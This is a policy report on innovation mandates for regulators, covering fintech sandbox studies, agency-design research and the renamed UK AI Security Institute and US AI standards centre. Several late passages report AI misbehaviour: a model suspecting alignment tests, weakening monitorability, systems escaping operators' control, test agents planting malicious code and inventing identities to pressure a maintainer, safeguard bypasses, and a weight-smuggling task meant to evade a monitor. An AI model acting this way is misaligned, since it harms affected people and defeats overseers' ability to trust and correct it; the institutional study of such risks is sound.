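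After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital than firms still waiting to enter. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1 per cent. A matched comparison of 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms of similar age, industry and location that never took part also showed an increase of about 15 per cent. The gain appeared in the first quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

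Cornelli and colleagues put the increase at $700,000, or 15 per cent of the average deal of $4.7 million. Deal sizes varied enormously, so a typical start-up probably gained much less. The pattern across firms is more informative than the dollar figure. Small and young firms benefited most, and firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law benefited less. The guidance itself probably helped, since a legal background should have made no difference if the sandbox had offered only good publicity. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reported that firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents after entering the sandbox.

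Comparing early with late entrants does not remove every form of selection. A firm might apply just as it is preparing to seek investors, so its funding would have risen anyway. The economists found no unusual rise in funding before entry, which is reassuring but does not rule this out, because past funding would not reveal a firm's plans to raise money.

A second British study is less favourable to the sandbox. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, paired each sandbox start-up with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same industry and year. In the 38 pairs with funding data, sandbox firms raised money in 17.4 per cent of quarters and the others in 12.8 per cent. But the sandbox firms had raised money in 19.6 per cent of quarters before they entered and 16.2 per cent afterwards. The study found no statistically significant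 change after entry, either in these pairs or when it compared early entrants with late ones. It concluded that the sandbox mattered more for picking out strong firms than for speeding them up.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues studied so few firms that the margin of error in their main estimate runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points in the chance of raising money to a rise of about 6. An increase of 3.1 points is well within that range. The sandbox may well have helped firms raise money, but the evidence depends on a few dozen start-ups and on how researchers analyse them.

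Hellmann and colleagues also looked at firms outside the sandbox. Two or three quarters after a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and after four quarters more of them were raising money. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study covered at most 23 industries and checked several different time lags. A plausible reason is that competitors copy what the regulator has accepted. The first British platform for buying shares in start-ups agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. Such copying could spread weak safeguards through an industry as well as good ones.

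None of these results measures protection. A sandbox firm might raise more capital because it now understands the rules, or because investors expect the regulator to go easy on a firm it has helped. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to assess effects on consumers or on financial stability.

### What regulators learned and whether consumers were harmed

Few studies have looked at either question. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, describes a "dearth of empirical research" on whether sandboxes work. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, reviewed ten years of fintech schemes and found that the available research covers funding and patents but not the effect on regulation more broadly. Both are law professors, and Allen has long criticized sandboxes, but the economists' own caveats support them on this point.

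Multitask theory would predict this gap. The FCA's evaluation covers applications, approval times and money raised, which are all easy to measure. The FCA admits that it could not quantify any improvement in competition, such as lower prices. But it can measure outcomes for consumers when it tries. In one test, HSBC and a start-up called Pariti offered customers automatic savings rules, and those customers saved around 20 per cent more than similar people outside the trial. The regulator could similarly track complaints and losses among sandbox firms' customers and compare them with those at other firms.

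Most of the evidence on learning comes from regulators' own accounts. The World Bank studied 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries and reported that they can improve regulators' understanding of new products and lead to changes in the rules. Colombia, for example, used its sandbox to help write rules on cybersecurity, cloud computing and payments. But some of the officials the bank interviewed credited open conversation with firms, which does not require a sandbox. A 2019 report for the United Nations, which Allen cites, similarly found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. An advice office can also talk to far more firms for the same money.

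The closest thing to a study of consumer protection comes from Canada, where securities regulators used sandboxes to supervise cryptocurrency trading platforms. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) found that the sandboxes reduced the largest risk, that a platform's managers would steal or lose their clients' assets, as happened at the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX, which collapsed in 2019. The regulators did worse with unfamiliar risks, which they tended to act on only if the risks resembled ones they knew from ordinary securities or had already done enough damage to attract public attention.

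Sarro's findings are a problem for the claim about information, because a sandbox is mainly supposed to help regulators spot new risks early. The Canadian scheme also blurred the line between a trial and normal business. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating under individual waivers whose terms sometimes differed without public explanation, and the regulators kept using such waivers long after platforms had nominally left the sandbox. This is a single case with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether customers would have fared better under the ordinary rules, but it suggests that regulators can be in close contact with an industry for years and still be slow to see what is new about it.

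Learning also takes staff time. Regulators estimated the cost of a sandbox at between $25,000 and $1 million, and the World Bank found that many had badly underestimated what it would take. It warned that sandboxes can place unexpected burdens on regulators, and that teams without enough people or skills may put consumers at risk, because they have to assess complicated products, design tests and supervise firms all at once. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament briefing by Marcelin, repeats the warning about burdens and scarce resources in discussing the AI Act.

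Demand for sandboxes can also be low. The first version of Australia's sandbox attracted one firm in seven months. Morocco's central bank considered a sandbox but dropped the idea, partly because most of the fintech proposals it received already fitted the existing rules. If a regulator has only a few technical experts and a sandbox takes up most of their week, promoting innovation makes it harder to protect the public, even though the experts learn from the work. The FCA was better able than most regulators to avoid this problem because it had so many staff.

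### Whether closeness leads to capture

Allen thinks sandboxes create ideal conditions for what she calls cognitive capture, in which officials adopt the industry's view of the world because they get most of their information from it. An official who has chosen a firm, advised it and publicly presented it as an innovator will find it awkward to announce that its product is dangerous. Allen compares such regulators to cheerleaders and suggests that they may hesitate to share bad news about "their" firms with other authorities.

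She adds that regulators learn from an unusual group of firms in sandboxes. Companies whose products already comply don't need a sandbox, and companies that deny the rules apply to them stay away. The second group may well include the companies a regulator most needs to understand.

Defenders of close contact reply that distance does not make a regulator neutral, because the regulator still depends on companies for the facts and gets them later and through lawyers. Complicated technology makes this worse, because an official who has never seen a product in use cannot tell which questions to ask. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's staff for the 737 MAX is an example. For these defenders, the remedy for capture is to hire experts who can argue with the company. Allen agrees that regulators need such expertise but disagrees that they have to relax rules or sponsor firms to learn.

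Both sides can cite Washington Mutual's failure. The FDIC worked at a distance from the bank and knew too little about it. The OTS was close to the bank and knew enough to act, but did not.

Better information and access are fairly weak reasons to give an innovation mandate to a regulator with a legal right to inspect, because it can already learn a great deal without promoting anyone. Early advice is a better reason, since firms are more likely to ask for help from officials whose job includes giving it. Access is a much stronger reason for a testing institute that has no powers.

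## The case that powers, money and independence matter more than the mandate

Some people think an innovation mandate weakens oversight, and others think it strengthens it. A third view is that the mandate's wording has little effect of its own and mostly reflects what the government already wants. A government that wants lighter oversight can rename a body, cut its budget and replace its head within a few months. If the body then opens fewer cases, the new name is the least likely of the three causes, because changing a name doesn't remove staff or powers. The wording is a worse guide to how a regulator will behave than what it can order companies to do, how many experts it can pay and who can sack its chief executive.

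### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, asked whether American regulators with additional tasks perform worse, or only seem to because of a few famous disasters. His statistics, first reported in a doctoral thesis with the same title (Carrigan, 2012), come from the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office worked with agencies to grade nearly every federal programme with this tool between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan took the part of each grade that measured whether a programme had met its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. He then averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes by agency, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets, to produce scores for 144 agencies.

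The 38 agencies that ran both regulatory and other programmes scored 47.9 on average, compared with 63.3 for the 11 that only regulated and 56.2 for the 95 that did not regulate. After Carrigan controlled for funding and political leanings, the mixed agencies still scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest, and the gap was the same when he compared agencies within the same department. Most other combinations, such as research alongside grants, made no clear difference.

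This appears to support the critics of dual mandates, but some details do not fit their usual explanation. Within the mixed agencies, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and the others 48.2. If the other tasks had crowded out regulation, the regulatory programmes should have scored lower. Confusion about priorities explains only a little of the gap between mixed agencies and others. In federal staff surveys, 29 per cent of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 per cent elsewhere. Accounting for this difference reduced the gap by 14 per cent.

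Funding had no significant relationship with the scores in the study, which is also a difficulty for the view that money matters most. But Carrigan measured total programme spending, which mostly reflects an agency's size, and a large agency can still have too few inspectors.

Carrigan's follow-up article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), bears more directly on the question about AI. It found that agencies with more programmes struggle largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. When an agency had to both support and restrain the same target, staff became less certain about the agency's priorities. A body that helps the AI companies it tests is in this position, so it would be a mistake to cite Carrigan as showing that mandates do not matter.

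One weakness of the scores, as the Cato Institute's reviewer pointed out, is that the executive branch was grading its own programmes. Agencies with more conservative leanings also scored higher under Bush. The difference in leanings between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with a gap of about 11 points, larger than the gap associated with mixing tasks. Carrigan adjusted for agencies' leanings using a survey of experts, but this is unlikely to remove all the bias.

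A bigger problem is that the scores measured success against a programme's own goals. A regulator with modest goals could meet them while the public remained at risk, so the similar scores for regulatory and other programmes are weak evidence that protection did not suffer.

The sample also includes only 11 pure regulators, so a rough calculation from Carrigan's figures can only place their lead over the mixed agencies between 1 and 30 points. His mixed group includes any regulator with a separate non-regulatory programme, whether or not that programme promoted the industry. And he compared different agencies over the same period instead of following agencies as their tasks changed. Congress may have given several tasks to agencies whose work was already unusually hard, in which case splitting them up would not close the gap.

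### What splitting an agency can fix

Carrigan's doubts about splitting agencies come mainly from his history of the Minerals Management Service, the offshore regulator that the US government broke up after the Deepwater Horizon spill. The Interior Department created the service in 1982 mainly because the US Geological Survey, which had been collecting oil and gas royalties, had neglected that job in favour of its scientific work. Offshore work had also been split between the Geological Survey, which supervised drilling, and another agency, which leased the seabed. The two duplicated some work and overlooked other tasks, so the department put leasing and supervision together in one offshore division.

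The new service kept its revenue collectors and offshore staff in different places, with different computer systems. Before 2010, Congress complained mostly about its revenue collection, while its offshore division won awards. If the pursuit of revenue had been crowding out safety, one would expect Congress to have complained more about the offshore division.

Leasing and safety were much closer together, and Carrigan accepts that they could conflict, but he attributes the outcome to politics. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, President George H. W. Bush banned drilling in many areas and Congress gave the service new duties to prevent spills. Budget cuts in those years fell mainly on the leasing side. From the mid-1990s, politicians wanted more oil. Congress reduced the royalties on deep-water drilling, and in 2006 ordered the service to offer more than eight million acres for lease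 within a year. Between 1996 and 2009 the budgets for leasing and for assessing oil reserves grew by 3.7 per cent a year, and the regulatory budget by 2.3 per cent.

The service's combination of tasks stayed basically the same, but its priorities changed with those of Congress and the president. Public opinion also shifted, from preferring environmental protection over economic growth by almost four to one in 1991 to slightly preferring growth by early 2010. Carrigan doubts that a regulator responsible only for safety would have acted very differently under such pressure.

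He does not think combining tasks is always better either. In his formal model, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), an agency with two missions can coordinate its work on both, but its staff may misjudge which mission politicians value more. Giving each mission its own agency avoids that confusion but loses the coordination. The better design depends on how closely the tasks are connected and how much politicians want both to succeed.

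Events after the break-up give his doubts some support. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) that the new safety bureau had made limited progress on investigations and still relied on procedures from before the disaster. A year later GAO blamed a lack of commitment from the bureau's leaders. The bureau eventually improved. According to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*, the auditors later found that it had met all their criteria for restructuring offshore oversight. Separation may have helped, but the improvements took years of management work.

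In July 2026 the Interior Department merged the leasing and safety bureaus again, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. Carrigan had described this cycle in Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018). He said that governments split agencies after a disaster, merge them again about 20 years later, and face a new set of problems each time.

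### Independence on paper and in practice

If politicians' wishes matter this much, a regulator's independence from politicians should matter too. Formal independence is what the law guarantees, while actual independence is how far a regulator makes its everyday decisions without political pressure. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) lists ways to measure both, and most of the table below follows that list. Gilardi and Maggetti also measure independence from the regulated industry.

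| Feature | Formal independence | Actual independence |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the head, and for how long | Whether ministers choose political allies |
| Dismissal | The grounds on which ministers can remove the head | Whether heads leave soon after a change of government |
| Budget | Whether the money comes from government or from fees | Whether ministers use funding to influence decisions |
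| Reporting line | Whether ministers approve reports or can overturn decisions | How often ministers intervene |
| Right to publish | Whether the body can release findings without permission | Whether embarrassing findings come out promptly |

This report adds the right to publish to their list. That right matters especially for a testing institute, which makes no binding decisions for a minister to overturn. Fees are also too complicated for a simple index to capture well. They reduce a regulator's dependence on ministers but can make it dependent on a large company instead, as the Office of Thrift Supervision was on Washington Mutual.

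Researchers disagree about how well formal independence predicts behaviour. Gilardi and Maggetti compared 16 European regulators and found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship between formal independence and independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator seemed more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator seemed less so. With so few cases, they could have missed a moderate effect.

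Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied a larger sample of 87 regulators in Western Europe. They used the careers of 321 chief executives as a sign of political influence, recording how long each lasted and how often one left within six months of a change of government. On average, 9 per cent of changes of government were followed by such a departure. They estimated that this share would be about 4 percentage points lower for a regulator one standard deviation more independent on paper. A country's general respect for the rule of law was an even better predictor.

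Job security is an imperfect measure of independence, because a chief executive who never annoys ministers may keep the job for years. One of the British examples also shows that independence need not mean stricter enforcement. In 2000 the government declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator. Some observers thought the real reason was that he had refused politically motivated demands for investigations.

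Evidence on the quality of regulators' work is scarcer. Hanretty and Koop (2017), in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, found that competition authorities in 30 developed countries did better work when they had more formal independence. This is probably the best evidence that a regulator's legal design affects its performance, but governments choose how much independence to grant. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, argues that they grant it partly because they fear a later government will reverse their policies. A government that cares enough to protect a policy this way might also fund it better.

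### Telling the mandate apart from the politics

The difficulty for anyone studying innovation mandates is confounding, which occurs when a third factor influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Here the third factor is what politicians want:

- political priorities → innovation mandate
- political priorities → powers, money and leadership → oversight

The dispute is about whether the mandate itself also affects oversight. Even if it doesn't, bodies with mandates could look weaker. Suppose ten governments want light oversight and cut their regulators' budgets, so each regulator scores 50 on oversight. Ten other governments leave budgets unchanged, and their regulators score 60. Eight governments in the first group and two in the second adopt an innovation mandate. Regulators with a mandate then average 52 and the others 58, even though the mandate had no effect.

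Confounding can also hide harm. The ICO received stronger investigative powers in the same law as its innovation duty, so its enforcement might increase even if the duty made officials more cautious about enforcing. Researchers can't solve this simply by adjusting for budgets and staffing. If a growth mandate leads a regulator to hire advisers instead of inspectors, the change in staff is part of the mandate's effect, and adjusting for it would remove that part from the estimate.

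More useful evidence would come from comparing bodies with different mandates under the same government, or bodies with the same mandate under different governments. British ministers have asked several regulators to support growth, but through instruments of different legal force. EU member states all have the same duty to provide an AI sandbox, but their politics and budgets differ. Both comparisons are imperfect, because competition and data protection regulators do different jobs and richer countries can hire more experts.

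The Financial Services Authority's history is good evidence that a regulator's conduct can change a great deal while its mandate stays the same. In 2005 its chairman cited the small team supervising HSBC as a good example, but in 2011 the FSA judged such staffing severely deficient. It had the same duty to consider competitiveness in both years, though a banking crisis and a change of government had come in between. This doesn't show that the duty was harmless in 2005.

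People who think mandates matter can reply that mandates may have an effect even if confounding makes it hard to measure, and that courts, staff and later ministers all rely on a mandate's wording. A company can go to court over a have-regard duty, so the regulator's lawyers will advise officials to take it seriously. Staff use the mandate to decide which work to put first, and Carrigan suggests in a follow-up article that conflicting instructions affect them. A statutory duty also outlasts the ministers who introduced it, so a successor who wants to push a regulator towards growth can point to an existing law instead of asking Parliament for a new one.

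Formal independence may be less durable than it looks. In the United States, an executive order from President Trump directs the heads of independent agencies to align their priorities with his administration's. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, describes the order as formalising what was already happening. A precise protective duty may then be worth more, because a court can enforce it even when the agency's leaders would rather follow the president.

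The reply about courts is much weaker for the UK institute and the US centre, whose innovation mandates consist of speeches, a name and a mission statement. Ministers and the White House can change what the two bodies do without changing any of these. The wording could still influence which experts apply to work there.

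## Whether the UK institute's work changed with its name

The UK institute's change of name on 14 February 2025 is a fairly good test of whether wording affects the institute's work, because little else changed that day. The institute kept its chair and parent department, and it still had no legal powers. If a new name and a minister's talk of growth can weaken a testing body by themselves, the institute should have studied fewer dangers or published less about them afterwards.

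Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He wanted the institute to focus on how AI could help people build chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It got a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. It would also partner with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess what advanced models can do in research with both peaceful and military uses. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

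Ministers were vague about whether the new name marked a change in the institute's work. In the UK government's press release, Kyle promised a "renewed focus" but also said that the work "won't change". Ten days later, his written statement to Parliament, headed AI Security Institute, presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done. In his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he also reassured companies that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". This was easy to promise because the institute had no legal powers.

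### What the institute stopped and started studying

When it launched in November 2023, the institute planned to study dangerous capabilities, AI's effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control, where people cannot stop AI from acting against their wishes. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) reported that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, had asked it to examine whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases when transport and emergency services use it. Meyer thought the renamed institute had dropped its work on societal risks altogether and no longer seemed to focus on loss of control.

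He was right about bias but mostly wrong about the rest. In his Munich speech, Kyle had called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic". After the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six areas of risk: cyberattacks, dual-use science, crime, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute has since published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, which it features on its home page. In June 2026 it also released a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

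The institute did drop its work on bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle offered two programmes as substitutes. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a small grant competition dating from 2023 for tools that reduce bias. The other was work on AI assurance, which supports firms that check AI products. Neither tests new models as the institute does, so nothing seems to have really replaced this part of its work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Meyer at the time that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to address such harms.

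An innovation mandate is a poor explanation for this loss. The institute kept testing whether models help people make weapons, and AI companies have more to fear from that finding than from a finding of bias. Meyer attributed the loss to diplomacy. Days before the renaming, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and the new Trump administration was hostile to work on discrimination.

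Work on loss of control seems to have grown. The research agenda describes 50 tasks that measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system must smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI noticing. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also mentions the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

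In May 2026, the institute's report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) warned that AI systems were likely to become harder to oversee. The report was based partly on interviews with 25 experts from companies, government, universities and campaign groups. The institute then checked this in its tests of unreleased models. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

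The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which accompanied the December report, states that "Alignment is not solved". In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, so this result casts doubt on reassuring test results. An institute anxious to promote AI would probably not have chosen to publish it.

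The renaming did not stop the institute from paying more attention to loss of control, but that does not mean that the new name helped. AI systems became far more capable between 2025 and 2026, and several escaped their operators' control during the summer of 2026. Almost any testing body would have done the same in those circumstances.

### Publication, access and money

The security framing may have made the institute less open. Kyle said in Munich that the government could not discuss the results of its tests publicly but would share them with allies. The research agenda leaves out details of the work on dual-use science, which is probably the most sensitive area. Secrecy is reasonable if publishing a result would help someone make a weapon, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how thorough this work is.

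Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, worried about the armed forces using commercial AI models. She thought tests done in the name of security could be "piecemeal or superficial" and lead to such systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. The UK institute's public findings look nothing like approvals, but her warning was about military systems, and there is too little public information about those to tell whether she was right.

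The institute has published a good deal in other areas. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart released results on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A year later the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, mentioned this but put more emphasis on the "huge strides" that companies had made. Between generations of models, the time testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours. A government that wants people to adopt AI will naturally prefer to emphasise that improvement.

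The institute also disclosed an embarrassing accident. According to Dunton (2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), it had given agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models internet access for a hacking test. The agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute would have found it difficult to hide an incident that affected real people, so this disclosure is weaker evidence of independence than disclosing something it could easily have hidden.

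After the accident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it could resume most testing, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The dip in its tests that summer therefore reflects the pause, not any new focus on growth.

In a more serious interruption, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. On 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

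The White House soon reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The test of Mythos 5.2 suggests that access before release resumed. Britain's innovation policy played no visible part. An institute that was equally dependent on American companies, but not described in terms of growth, would have lost access just as quickly.

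The institute's funding appears to have stayed steady. The June 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. At the £66 million a year that the institute reports, this would last a little over three and a half years, and the review set budgets for three to four years. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for several purposes, including frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools and hospitals, but the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives no separate figure for testing.

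Staffing is harder to track because officials keep giving the same figure of about a hundred technical experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical people despite paying less than companies do, so the new name does not seem to have deterred them.

Ministers have often justified this spending by its benefits to the economy. In March 2025 the UK government announced a £5 million fund for research on subjects such as AI misuse and presented it as a way to raise public confidence, adoption and growth. The money still paid for research on misuse. If ministers believe that people will only adopt AI they trust, arguments about growth can bring a testing body more money for work that protects the public.

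### Agreements with the companies it tests

The press release that renamed the institute also announced an agreement with Anthropic. A new Sovereign AI unit in Kyle's department would explore with the company how AI could improve public services and scientific research. Meyer noted that the two sides mentioned no money and that the deal was not exclusive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he looked forward to government agencies using its model Claude and, in the same statement, promised to keep working with the institute.

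In July 2025 the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered public services, data centres and closer research with the institute. That December it reached a science agreement with Google DeepMind, and the institute signed its own research memorandum with the company. In January 2026 the government picked Anthropic to help build an assistant for its main website, which made the state a customer of a company whose models it tested.

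When a government courts a company, officials might choose tests the company doesn't mind, soften a sentence, or hold back a finding until after an investment announcement. They are unlikely to falsify a test. Keeping the deals in a separate unit gives some protection, but in 2025 the unit and the institute answered to the same minister. Anthropic is also a backer of the Alignment Project.

People also move between the two sides. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's plan for growth through AI. He did not run the institute, so the case is stronger evidence about the government around it than about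 its tests.

So far the published record shows no favouritism. The institute has reported misbehaviour by models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had agreements with the government. But favouritism would be hard to detect, because most leading Western developers have some agreement with Britain, which leaves few others for comparison. The institute could also favour a developer by not publishing critical findings, and the published record would not reveal this. Publishing results on a fixed timetable, whatever they showed, would be better evidence of impartiality than more critical reports.

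The AI Security Institute (2026) gave its bluntest warning in a letter to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had it published that afternoon. The warning suited him because he was about to propose an international agreement on AI safety, and a prime minister with other plans could have chosen not to publish it.

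### Political protection and the missing law

One can defend the renaming as a way to keep the institute alive. In early 2025 "AI safety" was becoming an unpopular phrase in Washington, and it was removed from the US institute's name that June. British ministers wanted growth and good relations with the Trump administration. Few politicians oppose protecting the country from terrorists and hackers, and a team with partners in defence and intelligence is harder to close than a group of researchers worried about the future. The institute has since survived a change of prime minister and a reorganisation of its department. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham, a Labour prime minister, praised the Conservative Sunak for creating it.

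This defence is plausible but impossible to test, because nobody knows whether ministers would have cut an institute that kept "Safety" in its name. The security framing did not protect the institute from the White House's request in September 2026. It may even have made the request easier to justify, since the American officials also cited security, saying they wanted to be sure that US systems were safe before anyone shared the models abroad.

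The institute could still acquire a real innovation mandate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry of firms that test and certify AI, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that ministers would have to widen its remit. Such firms earn money when customers demand careful testing, so promoting them would conflict less with protecting the public than promoting AI developers would. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against asking the institute to lead the use of AI in public services, because it has too few technical staff to divide between more tasks.

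The institute still lacks legal powers. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do so. After the summer's incidents, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, pointed instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to improve their defences and report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not give the institute a right to test anyone's model.

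In October, Narayan promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". On the same day, the AI Security Institute stressed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. In a November plan, Burnham likewise asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help. A law could stop a company from withdrawing its cooperation because it disliked a finding. It might do less if the events of September were repeated, because companies would then face a British law requiring access and an American government asking them to refuse it.

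## What the US centre tests under its innovation mandate

The US centre received its innovation mandate on 3 June 2025, when Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name. The UK institute had kept most of its work when it changed its name four months earlier, but the US centre also got a new list of tasks, several of which concern competition with China. Its record is hard to judge because a test that exposes a dangerous Chinese model both protects the model's users and helps its American competitors.

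### The statement of June 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the centre. The table classifies each as protection, promotion or geopolitics. Geopolitics here means work that serves the American government's rivalry with other states. The last column gives the closest match in the original plan for the institute, from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

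| Task in 2025 | Kind | Closest match in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards | Protection, some promotion | Standards for safety, security and testing |
| Make voluntary agreements and test for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Protection | Evaluating the most advanced models |
| Compare American and adversary systems, and track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of competition | Geopolitics | None |
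| Look for security flaws, backdoors and malign influence in adversaries' systems | Protection and geopolitics | None |
| Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Protection | Coordination across government |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and secure US dominance of AI standards | Promotion and geopolitics | Aligning work with allied countries' institutes |

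The centre's role as "industry's primary point of contact" comes before the list of tasks and is given as the reason for them. The role mainly serves companies, which no longer have to work out which agency to approach. But its stated purpose includes testing, so it may also help the centre see new models early.

Most of the six tasks involve some protection, but of a narrower kind than in 2023. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name. The original plan included ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also listed work on algorithmic discrimination and privacy. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) described a remit that went beyond national security to public safety and individual rights. The 2025 list includes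 none of these. Under it, the centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks", which could exclude dangers that nobody has yet shown in practice, although the three risks listed are only examples.

The U.S. Department of Commerce was already talking about innovation in May 2024, when its announcement of the institute's strategy included the line "Safety fosters innovation". Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, instead described earlier rules as an obstacle and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had no power to limit anyone, so the promise changed little for companies in practice, but it showed the staff how he viewed caution.

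The centre's task of opposing foreign regulation creates the most direct conflict. If the centre publishes evidence that an American model is dangerous, an EU regulator can cite it as a reason for stricter rules, which the centre then has to argue against. The 2023 plan gave the institute no comparable reason to withhold such evidence.

Early reactions to the conversion differed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He pointed to the remaining work on model evaluation and security, and thought the harder problem was getting the centre enough resources and authority. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.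 Both commented within weeks of the announcement, when the centre had hardly any record under its new name.

### How a voluntary testing agreement works

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the centre's first voluntary testing agreements in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after release. It would study the models' capabilities and risks with the companies and suggest safety improvements, working closely with the UK institute.

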